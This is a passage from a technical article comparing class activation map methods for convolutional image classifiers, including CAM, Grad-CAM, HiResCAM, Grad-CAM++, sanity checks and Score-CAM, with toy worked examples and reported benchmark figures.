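| CAM, original GoogLeNet | 60.09 | 49.34 |
| Pixel gradients, GoogLeNet | 61.31 | 50.55 |
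| Pixel gradients, VGG | 61.12 | 51.46 |

The original GoogLeNet already ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so it needs no changes. It classifies better than the modified version but localises worse, probably because its last grid has 7×7 cells instead of 14×14.

These error rates overstate how often the boxes are wrong, because a misclassified picture counts as a failure regardless of its heatmap. The modified VGG misclassified 33.4% of the pictures. Of those it classified correctly, about 64% had a good enough box.

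On the separate test set, the modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 37.1% by changing the five guesses to a tight and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and one loose box for the third. When trained on annotated boxes, AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and GoogLeNet had 26.7%. CAM therefore came close to the older network, AlexNet, without training on any boxes. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because researchers have newer localisation benchmarks.

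Using class weights doesn't guarantee better bounding boxes. On photographs of 200 bird species, CAM located the bird correctly in 41.0% of cases at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 5.5% for chance. Wei and colleagues' sum of feature maps, which uses no class weights, got 76.79% of its bird boxes right at the same threshold. The networks and box-drawing methods also differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the class weights. But the weights for one species plausibly emphasise the markings that distinguish it from other birds, and a box around those markings can be much smaller than the bird.

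### Weights from gradients

Grad-CAM gets its channel weights from the gradient of the class score, without changing the network. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when one activation changes slightly. In the example, raising the top-left cell of the dog-face map from 8 to 9 raises that map's mean from 2 to 2.25 and the score for "dog" from 2.5 to 2.75. The gradient for that cell is therefore 0.25.

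The software first runs the picture through the network and selects the score of the target class, before the softmax. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, then works backwards from that score to the target layer. This gives one gradient for each cell of each feature map. The channel weight is their mean over the cells:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where yᶜ is the score of class c. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU.

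This procedure does not require global average pooling or a single linear layer. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to an unmodified VGG-16, and also to networks that caption images or answer questions about them. In one example, the question is what colour the fire hydrant is, and the picture shows a red hydrant with a yellow cap. The heatmap marks the lower part of the hydrant for the answer "red" and the cap for "yellow".

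Grad-CAM can also use an earlier target layer, though usually with worse results. In a 200-layer ResNet, heatmaps from the last set of blocks still separated a cat from a dog. Heatmaps from earlier sets, whose grids have a different resolution, did not highlight the right animal.

In VGG-16, the gradient can differ from cell to cell within one feature map, and Grad-CAM averages these values into a single weight. Selvaraju and colleagues describe this weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow. This approximation can be misleading in networks that don't have CAM's architecture.

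### Why the two methods coincide

In CAM's architecture, the averaging loses nothing. If one cell of map k rises by a small amount d, the map's mean rises by d/Z and the class score by wₖᶜ × d/Z. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell:

∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ(i, j) = wₖᶜ / Z

The mean of Z equal numbers is that number, so

αₖᶜ = wₖᶜ / Z

Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by the number of cells. The divisor is the same for every channel and class, so it changes only the heatmap's overall brightness, and normalisation removes that difference. If the network sums the cells instead of averaging them, as in Zhou and colleagues' formula, the two methods' weights are equal.

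The example has four cells, so every Grad-CAM value should be a quarter of the corresponding CAM value. The table shows the weights and the resulting maps before the ReLU.

| | Dog face weight | Cat face weight | Fur weight | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, "dog" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, "dog" | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0 |
| CAM, "cat" | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 6 |
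| Grad-CAM, "cat" | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Selvaraju and colleagues report identical localisation errors for CAM and Grad-CAM on the original GoogLeNet, 60.09% for top-1 and 49.34% for top-5. The proof implies such a match, but these figures only weakly confirm it. They are exactly the ones Zhou and colleagues had published for CAM with a threshold of 20%, whereas Grad-CAM's threshold was 15%. A different threshold would normally change at least a few boxes, so the reported figures may partly repeat the older result.

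CAM needs a modified VGG-16, so the two methods explain different networks in this comparison. Grad-CAM had a slightly lower top-1 localisation error (56.51% compared with 57.20%), while CAM had a lower top-5 error (45.14% compared with 46.41%). Grad-CAM's small top-1 lead comes from classification, as the unmodified VGG-16 misclassified only 30.38% of the pictures. Among correctly classified pictures, Grad-CAM's box was accurate enough in about 62% of cases and CAM's in about 64%.

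### What the signs do

A channel's weight is positive if more of its pattern would raise the class score, and negative if more would lower it. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises types of places, using an existing method to name each filter. For "bookstore", the filters with the highest weights detected books and shelves, while those with the most negative weights detected sky, roads, water and cars.

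Much of the separation between classes comes from the negative weights. In the example, fur counts equally for both animals, so it doesn't help distinguish them. If the method dropped the negative weights before adding the maps, the dog map would be 10 on the dog and 2 on the cat, and the cat map would be 2 on the dog and 6 on the cat, so each map would also highlight the wrong animal.

Grad-CAM applies its ReLU after adding the weighted maps, so channels with negative weights still contribute to the sum. The ReLU sets a cell to zero only where they outweigh the channels with positive weights. In the example, this changes a single value, the −2 on the dog in the cat map.

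Selvaraju and colleagues tested several such choices on ImageNet localisation. Standard Grad-CAM had a top-1 error of 59.65%, which rose to 74.98% without the ReLU. They attribute the increase to negative values that indicate confusion between classes.

Normalisation probably contributes as well, since a threshold at 15% of the maximum would discard negative cells anyway. Without the ReLU, the cat map ranges from −2 to 6, and rescaling it to between 0 and 1 raises the empty cells from 0 to 0.25. These cells then pass the threshold, so the box grows to include them.

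Another variant used the absolute value of every gradient, so that evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. This should make the heatmap much worse at distinguishing classes. In the example, the cat map would have a value of 6 on both animals. Yet the localisation error fell slightly, to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test doesn't fully measure how well a heatmap distinguishes classes. This limitation also applies to the other ImageNet figures here.

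Reversing the sign of the gradients before applying the ReLU recovers the negative values that it would otherwise remove. The resulting heatmap, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation, marks the regions that lower the class score. For "cat" in the example, it would mark the dog.

### Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Earlier gradient methods went all the way back to the pixels, so they show fine details such as whiskers and the edges of ears, which a 14×14 grid can't show. One of them, guided backpropagation, keeps a gradient at each ReLU during the backward pass only if both the gradient and the unit's activation are positive. Deconvolution, an older, related method, keeps positive gradients whether or not the unit was active.

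Selvaraju and colleagues called these methods poorly class-discriminative because, in their photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation highlighted both animals for "tiger cat". In the workshop version of their paper, they describe the visualizations for "tiger cat" and "boxer" as indistinguishable.

The example suggests one reason for this. For "dog", the gradients are positive for the dog-face and fur channels and negative for the cat-face channel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradients and follows the positive ones back to the pixels. The fur filter was active on both animals, so the cat's fur appears in the picture for "dog" and the dog's fur appears in the picture for "cat". A real network has many more layers, and the method discards negative gradients at each ReLU.

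One localisation test fits this account. When Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM's weights with the deconvolution rule, the error rose from 59.65% to 83.95%, and they concluded that negative gradients carry important information about the class. The guided backpropagation rule lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%, but made their example pictures less class-discriminative.

*Guided Grad-CAM* enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the picture from guided backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, eyes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog.

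The Grad-CAM heatmap provides the class discrimination by selecting the region. Guided backpropagation adds the details inside that region, which would look much the same for another class. The stripes may therefore not be what made the network choose "tiger cat" over some other cat.

### Can people tell which class a picture explains?

To test class discrimination, Selvaraju and colleagues took PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs with exactly two annotated classes. They made visualizations with four methods: guided backpropagation, deconvolution, and each of these multiplied by Grad-CAM. They used VGG-16 and AlexNet networks that they had fine-tuned on VOC photographs.

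The participants were 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw one of the pictures and answered the question "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" The study used 90 combinations of photograph and class, with nine answers for each, or 810 answers per method.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44 |
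| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23 |
| Deconvolution | 53.33 |
| Deconvolution with Grad-CAM | 60.37 |

The workshop version makes clear that the workers chose between the two classes in the photograph, so guessing would give about 50%. Guided backpropagation did slightly worse than that. Adding Grad-CAM raised accuracy by almost 17 percentage points for guided backpropagation and 7 for deconvolution, so the workers got some information about the class from the heatmap. But even with Grad-CAM, they chose the wrong class in nearly four out of ten cases. The two versions with Grad-CAM differ by only seven answers out of 810, so the study doesn't show that one is better than the other.

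The workers never saw a plain Grad-CAM heatmap, a CAM heatmap or an averaged map, so the study can't show how well people would do with the heatmap alone.

In a second study, 54 workers compared the two networks. For photographs that both networks had classified correctly, they saw one picture from each network and rated which seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. Positive scores favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network. The mean score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Both kinds of picture therefore helped people recognise the better network, but guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect.

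### Heatmaps for classes the network rejects

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered their photograph of the cat and the dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" fell almost to zero. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for those two classes still highlighted the right animals, while the heatmap for "airliner" seemed to highlight the background.

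They regard this as robustness to such changes. It also means that a clear heatmap for "boxer" doesn't show that the network predicts "boxer", because normalisation scales the strongest cell to 1 even if the network assigns that class a probability near zero.

A heatmap's values before normalisation can help to reject a class. In a modified pointing game, Selvaraju and colleagues drew heatmaps for a network's five most probable classes and rejected a class if the highest value in its heatmap was below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit, so this version, unlike the original, penalised methods that produced high values for every class. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, the contrastive method of Zhang and colleagues.

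### The comparison with occlusion maps

To test faithfulness, which the human studies don't measure, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps. To make each map, they covered one patch of the photograph at a time, ran the network again and recorded how far the class score changed. For their illustrations they tried patches from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and found 35×35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

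They then calculated the rank correlation between each heatmap and the occlusion map. It is 1 if both put the regions in the same order of importance and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These are the means over 2,510 VOC photographs:

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |

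In the four-cell example, if covering a quarter of the image sets its cell to 0 in every feature map, the drop in each class's score would exactly equal Grad-CAM's value for that cell before the ReLU. Covering the top-left quarter would lower the "dog" score by 2.5 and raise the "cat" score by 0.5, and Grad-CAM's values for that cell are 2.5 and −0.5. Covering the bottom-right quarter would leave the "dog" score unchanged and lower the "cat" score by 1.5, matching Grad-CAM's values of 0 and 1.5.

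In real networks, however, a patch affects many cells, and VGG-16's fully connected layers make the score more than a sum over cells. The ReLU also sets every region that lowers the score to 0, so the heatmap, unlike the occlusion map, can't rank those regions.

Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion better than the earlier methods did, and Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that it is more faithful to the model. But its correlation with occlusion was only 0.254, so the two methods often rank regions differently. On a network that answers questions about pictures, the correlations with occlusion were much higher, at 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation.

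CAM's lower figure must come from the network or from the treatment of negative cells, not from a worse formula, because both methods rank the positive cells identically on a network that allows CAM.

The comparison also doesn't include an averaged map. In a photograph with one object, covering the object usually lowers the score, so an averaged map that marks the object would also agree with the occlusion map. It is therefore unknown how much of the 0.254 depends on the class weights. Later experiments directly tested how sensitive these heatmaps are to the class.

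## When averaging gradients misleads

For each channel, Grad-CAM replaces the gradients at all positions with their mean. An averaged activation map instead averages over the channels at each position. Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing in a network that ends in global average pooling. In other networks, the gradients within a channel can differ between positions, so the brightest spot in the heatmap may be a region that lowered the class score.

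### One channel with two cells

Suppose the target layer has a single channel with two cells, whose activations are 1 and 4. The next layer is linear, with a weight of 3 for the first cell and −1 for the second. The class score is 3×1 − 1×4 = −1, and the gradient at each cell equals that cell's weight.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients 3 and −1 to get a channel weight of 1, so its heatmap has a 1 in the first cell and a 4 in the second. The heatmap is brightest in the second cell, even though that cell is evidence against the class. Setting its activation to 0 would raise the class score from −1 to 3, while setting the first cell's activation to 0 would lower the score to −4.

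With only one channel, normalisation removes any positive weight, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is identical to the averaged activation map. With more channels, Grad-CAM can favour one channel over another, but it can't favour one cell over another within a channel. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that each channel's contribution either keeps the pattern of its activations or reverses all their signs.

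### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell and then adds up the channels:

HiResCAM for class c = Σₖ (∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ) ⊙ Aₖ

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example, this gives 3 and −4. After the ReLU only the first cell remains.

The proof of its faithfulness is short. Suppose the last feature maps go straight into one fully connected layer, with a weight wₖᶜ(i, j) for each cell of each map. The class score is

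score of class c = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖᶜ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j) + bᶜ

The gradient for each activation is its weight, so HiResCAM's products are the terms the network adds up to get the score. Each cell's value is its contribution to the score, and these values add up to the score minus the bias.

The result depends on how the network ends and holds only when the target layer is the last convolutional one.

| After the last convolutional layer | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
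|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one linear layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact | Exact, and the same map |
| One fully connected layer with a weight for every cell | Can mark the wrong cells | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

For many standard networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same heatmap at the last layer. They can differ at earlier layers, but the proof no longer applies there.

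The unit from the dog and cat example that computes ReLU(mean of dog face − mean of cat face) shows how HiResCAM can overstate a region's effect when there are several layers. HiResCAM assigns 2 to the dog's cell and −1 to the cat's, which correctly add up to the unit's output of 1. But removing the dog lowers the output only from 1 to 0, because the ReLU prevents negative outputs, so the dog's true effect is 1, half of HiResCAM's value.

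### Bigger and rounder heatmaps

To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin needed networks for which the heatmaps differ. They built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, and tested them on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012.

The first test measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 for every class, because the proof makes its own map the standard of comparison. Grad-CAM's class averages ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, which shows that the two methods produce different heatmaps on real photographs.

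Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who didn't know which method had made each one. Five workers compared the size, shape and focus of each pair. For 16 of the 20 classes, they judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger more often than HiResCAM's. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's as larger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. Potted plants were the clearest exception, with 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM.

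For most classes, the workers also found Grad-CAM more focused on the object. Its mean IoU with the annotated outlines was slightly higher too, at 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Averaging can spread a channel's weight over parts of the object that the network didn't use, which makes the heatmap match the object's outline better but explain the network's output less accurately.

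The same spreading can also make a heatmap highlight the wrong place. In chest scans with two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap might reject the network for a mistake it hadn't made. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Three other ways to use the gradients

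Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM start from the same gradients. Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM still reduce them to one weight per channel, but LayerCAM keeps a separate value for each cell.

*Grad-CAM++* discards the negative gradients and takes a weighted sum of the positive ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed it to locate objects better, including when a picture contains several objects of the same class.

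*XGrad-CAM* takes a weighted average of all the gradients, in which strongly active cells count for more. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, give its formula, which, apart from a constant factor, is

αₖᶜ = Σᵢⱼ [ Aₖ(i, j) / total activation of map k ] × ∂yᶜ/∂Aₖ(i, j)

In the two-cell example, the weight is (1/5)×3 + (4/5)×(−1) = −0.2. The heatmap values before the ReLU are −0.2 and −0.8, which add up to −1, the correct score. XGrad-CAM therefore computes the channel's total contribution correctly but distributes it in proportion to the activations, so the first cell ends up negative even though it raised the score by 3.

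*LayerCAM* also discards the negative gradients, but it multiplies each remaining gradient by the activation in the same cell. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues wanted reliable maps from several layers of a network so that they could combine the rough location from a late layer with the finer detail from earlier ones.

The table compares the five methods on the two cells, before the final ReLU.

| Method | Treatment of the gradients | First cell | Second cell |
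|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean over all cells | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive ones | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean weighted by activation | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| HiResCAM | Kept in each cell | 3 | −4 |
| LayerCAM | Kept in each cell if positive | 3 | 0 |

LayerCAM and HiResCAM agree here after the ReLU, but they can differ with more channels. Suppose a second channel has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1 in the second cell. HiResCAM's value there becomes −4 + 2 = −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. LayerCAM has already discarded the −4, so its value is 2 and it marks a cell that lowered the score overall.

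Fahim and colleagues also multiply gradients and activations cell by cell, then apply a ReLU to get what they call a global guidance map. They multiply every feature map by this guidance map before applying Grad-CAM's weights. Because the guidance map is the same for every channel, their heatmap is HiResCAM's map multiplied by Grad-CAM's, and it is dark wherever either of those is dark.

### What Grad-CAM++ adds

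The weighting in Grad-CAM++ looks elaborate, but it may do very little. Write g for the gradient of the class score in one cell of a feature map and S for the sum of all the activations in that map. Most programs give the cell a coefficient of

β = 1 / (2 + S × g)

and use the sum of β × ReLU(g) over the cells as the channel weight. If S × g is small compared with 2, every β is close to 1/2. The channel weight is then half the sum of the positive gradients, and normalisation removes the factor of a half.

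Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that this is what usually happens. For one photograph, the coefficients in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, leaving aside outliers. They also clustered around 1/2 over 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. (In the two-cell example, β is 1/17 for the first cell, because gradients as large as 3 are unrealistic.)

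The outliers come from cells where S × g is close to −2, which makes the formula divide by a number close to zero. Over the whole collection, the coefficients ranged from −1,398,101 to 559,241. Lerma and Lucas see no reason why such a cell should matter so much, and the method discards it anyway because its gradient is negative.

Lerma and Lucas also reject the derivation of the formula. It starts from one equation for the class score and uses it to find a coefficient for every cell in every channel. For a layer with 512 channels of 14×14 cells, that equation has 100,352 unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. The derivation reaches a single answer by treating the coefficients as constants during differentiation, even though they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² for α by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer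 is α = x.

A faulty derivation can still produce a useful method, so they also compared the heatmaps. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and recorded the network's probability for the correct class. The table gives the geometric mean of the ratio between two methods' probabilities, taken over the 4,219 photographs that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. "Positive Grad-CAM" is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to 0.

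| Comparison | Gradients of the score | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ / Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive Grad-CAM / Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ / Positive Grad-CAM | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the gain over Grad-CAM comes from dropping the negative gradients. Grad-CAM++ and Positive Grad-CAM are nearly interchangeable when they use gradients of the probability. They match less closely with gradients of the score, because the ratio varies more between images (the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.41, compared with 0.11 for the probability). "Practically equivalent" is therefore a fair description of the average but less so of individual heatmaps, and the test covers only one network.

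When Chattopadhyay and colleagues let Grad-CAM++ use negative gradients as well as positive ones, it did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 VOC photographs. They concluded that positive gradients are critical for judging a channel's importance.

Dropping the negative gradients can make a heatmap less specific to its class. In the dog and cat example, the negative weights keep the wrong animal out of each class map. Their absence may explain why Grad-CAM++ produced much the same heatmap for "albatross" and "ruddy turnstone" on the albatross photographs that Fahim and colleagues examined.

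### Randomising the network

If a heatmap explains a trained network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues started with the layer that produces the class scores and worked back towards the input, computing a new heatmap at each stage. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

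In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on the mislabelled pictures. The network could only memorise the labels. It got more than 95% of the training pictures right but did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Both tests compare heatmaps by eye and with similarity measures such as rank correlation. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM and plain pixel gradients pass. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail, since their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers were random. For example, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same heatmap for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray as for one with completely random weights.

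Grad-CAM doesn't clearly pass on every measure. On SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, its heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods. This may be partly because Grad-CAM's heatmaps are smooth, since two blurry maps enlarged from a small grid can look alike even when their peaks differ.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test an averaged activation map, but it would certainly fail the first stage of their test. That stage randomises only the layer that produces the class scores. An averaged map doesn't use this layer, so the heatmap would stay exactly the same while the network's predictions became worthless. Eigen-CAM would fail for the same reason. CAM's heatmap would change, because its channel weights come from that layer.

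Once the randomisation reaches the feature maps, an averaged map can also change, but the size of the change is unknown. Random filters still respond to edges and contrast, so the map might remain bright on the object. The result of the shuffled-label test is also unknown, because the network trained on shuffled labels would have learned different filters.

Whether a method fails a sanity check can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing more than one object and trained networks to classify different ones, for example the digit or the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the check. The paper keeps the principle that an explanation must depend on the model, but it finds no reason in these checks to prefer either method.

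Showing that a heatmap changes with the network's weights does little on its own to establish that it marks the right region. Grad-CAM's heatmap passes this test but can still mark the wrong cell, as in the two-cell example.

### A network that cannot use part of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested for this error with a network whose predictions cannot depend on the bottom of the picture. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last convolutional layer has 256 maps of 14×14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set the weights for the lowest nine rows of cells to 0. Some pixels in the area those rows cover can still influence cells higher up, so only the lowest 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, have no influence on the predictions.

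The network still worked reasonably well after training on ImageNet. It classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

The test pictures show two animals of the same class, one above the other, and only the upper animal can affect the prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 pictures. For the first, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, they used an image generator to make more natural scenes.

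The measure is the square root of the sum of the heatmap's squared values in the unusable strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. It should be 0. The table multiplies the results by 100, so a uniform heatmap would score about 49.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
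| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All the methods except HiResCAM fail because they multiply each feature map by a single number, so they can highlight cells that have no influence on the class score. This includes Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which choose their channel weights without gradients, and Opti-CAM, which searches for the weights whose heatmap, used as a mask on the image, gives the highest class score. If the second cell's gradient in the two-cell example is changed to 0, the mean gradient becomes 1.5. Grad-CAM then gives the cells 1.5 and 6, although the second has no influence on the score. HiResCAM gives them 3 and 0.

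An averaged activation map would almost certainly fail too, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't include one. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it responds to the lower animal as it does to the upper one, and averaging doesn't remove that response. Eigen-CAM, which also ignores the class, had the worst score, slightly higher than a uniform heatmap's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also left out LayerCAM, which would score 0 because the gradients in the blocked cells are 0.

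Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. If the linear layer ignores the lower half of the maps and there are more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is still positive wherever the picture isn't black. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network. With random weights, the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU keeps only the positive values, so the average has to be above 0.

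The failure doesn't occur in networks that end in global average pooling. Their final layer has one weight per channel, so it can't ignore some cells of a map and use others. VGG-16 could learn such a pattern, but probably not one as extreme as nine empty rows. The experiment shows that the error is possible, but not how large it is in ordinary networks.

HiResCAM's heatmap can also mislead, despite its perfect score. It is blank over the lowest 61% of the picture, although only the lowest 24% has no influence. Blocked cells cover the 37% in between, but the pixels there can still affect the prediction through cells higher up. HiResCAM correctly assigns the blocked cells zero contribution. The error arises when the software enlarges the grid and treats each cell as if it represented the pixels it covers.

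### Which pixels a cell stands for

Xinyi Zhang and Manuel Günther tested this assumption on ordinary networks in *FAME*. Their method, feature activation map explanation, changes the picture to find the pixels that influence a chosen output. To examine one cell of the last feature maps, it adjusts the pixels in up to 500 small steps, each pushing the activations of all the channels in that cell towards 0. It takes the pixels that changed most to be the ones the cell depends on. The heatmap is a blurred map of these changes.

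They applied this to ResNet-101, whose last feature maps have 7×7 cells, with a photograph of a bear. Some cells depended mainly on a small area, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background around it. In a shallower face recognition network, the cells depended on roughly the pixels beneath them, but in deeper ones the top row of cells depended on the middle of the face.

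Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged heatmaps are unreliable for deep networks. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they don't report how far a typical cell's influence extends or shifts. Their method also finds only one set of changes that silences a cell, and another set might work equally well. Still, the examples show that the assumption behind enlarging heatmaps needs testing before anyone relies on it.

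This problem affects every method that enlarges a grid of cells, including HiResCAM, LayerCAM and the averaged activation map. Better channel weights can't fix it, and the proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover it because the proof is about cells. A bright cell over the bear's ear may be activated partly by the grass beside the bear.

FAME can also explain a class score directly, by finding the pixels that change it most. Zhang and Günther compared it with other methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, five from each class. At a threshold of 0.3, its IoU with the annotated boxes was 46.09%, against 38.76% for both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. FAME also did better when they removed the most important 10% of the pixels, but slightly worse when they removed 50%. The figures for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical, as expected, because the two methods are algebraically equivalent for networks with global average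 pooling, such as the ResNets in the study.

Averaging does make a difference in their face recognition networks, which flatten the last feature maps instead of pooling them. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for these networks looked spatially inconsistent, and a cell-by-cell version scored better on all their insertion tests. FAME scored higher still on most of them, but needs hundreds of passes through the network for each heatmap, while Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

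## Measuring each channel's effect with Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of removing a channel. Suppose a unit after the target layer adds the means of the dog-face and fur maps, but its output can't exceed 1. Both means are 2 in the example picture, so their sum of 4 is far above the limit. A tiny change in either map leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0 and Grad-CAM gives both channels zero weight. Yet removing both channels would drop the output to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

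Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure each channel's effect by making a large change and running the network again. Score-CAM hides parts of the image, and Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time. Both still multiply each feature map by a single number, so they can highlight regions that the network can't use, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found.

### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, use each feature map as a mask. The software enlarges map k to the size of the picture X and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which gives the mask Hₖ. It then multiplies the picture by the mask, so that only the regions where the channel was active stay bright. The network classifies the masked picture, and the software records how far the score of class c rises above its score for a black picture X₀:

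Sₖ = score of c for (X ⊙ Hₖ) − score of c for X₀

The paper gives two versions of the channel weight. In its definition of the method, the weight is Sₖ itself. In its algorithm, the weight is a softmax over the channels:

αₖᶜ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Both versions then sum the weighted maps as usual. The softmax makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against a class. It also cancels the black image's score, which is the same for every channel.

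The paper also defines the score inconsistently, as a probability in its notation and a logit in its algorithm. The four-cell example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose hiding a cell sets it to 0 in all three maps. The dog-face mask then shows only the dog, the cat-face mask only the cat, and the fur mask both animals. The "dog" scores for these pictures are 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and the "cat" scores are −0.5, 1.5 and 1.

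| Channel weights | Dog map: dog's cell | Dog map: cat's cell | Cat map: dog's cell | Cat map: cat's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in score | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Softmax of the scores | 5.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 3.69 |
| Softmax of the probabilities | 4.92 | 2.29 | 2.92 | 3.07 |
| Equal weights (averaged map) | 4 | 2.67 | 4 | 2.67 |

With probabilities, the dog is almost as bright as the cat in the cat map. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials differ by a factor of at most 2.72, and the heatmap stays fairly close to the averaged map. Raw scores separate the cat from the dog better in this example, although Wang and colleagues show a photograph in which the softmax did better.

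The fur channel gets the same weight for "dog" as the dog-face channel, although it contributes only half as much to the score. This happens because the masked picture's score depends on everything visible in the region, including patterns that other channels detect. A channel that contributes nothing to the "dog" score would also get a weight of 2.5 if it were active on the dog. This may be one reason why, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), Score-CAM can emphasise regions that are highly activated but irrelevant to the class.

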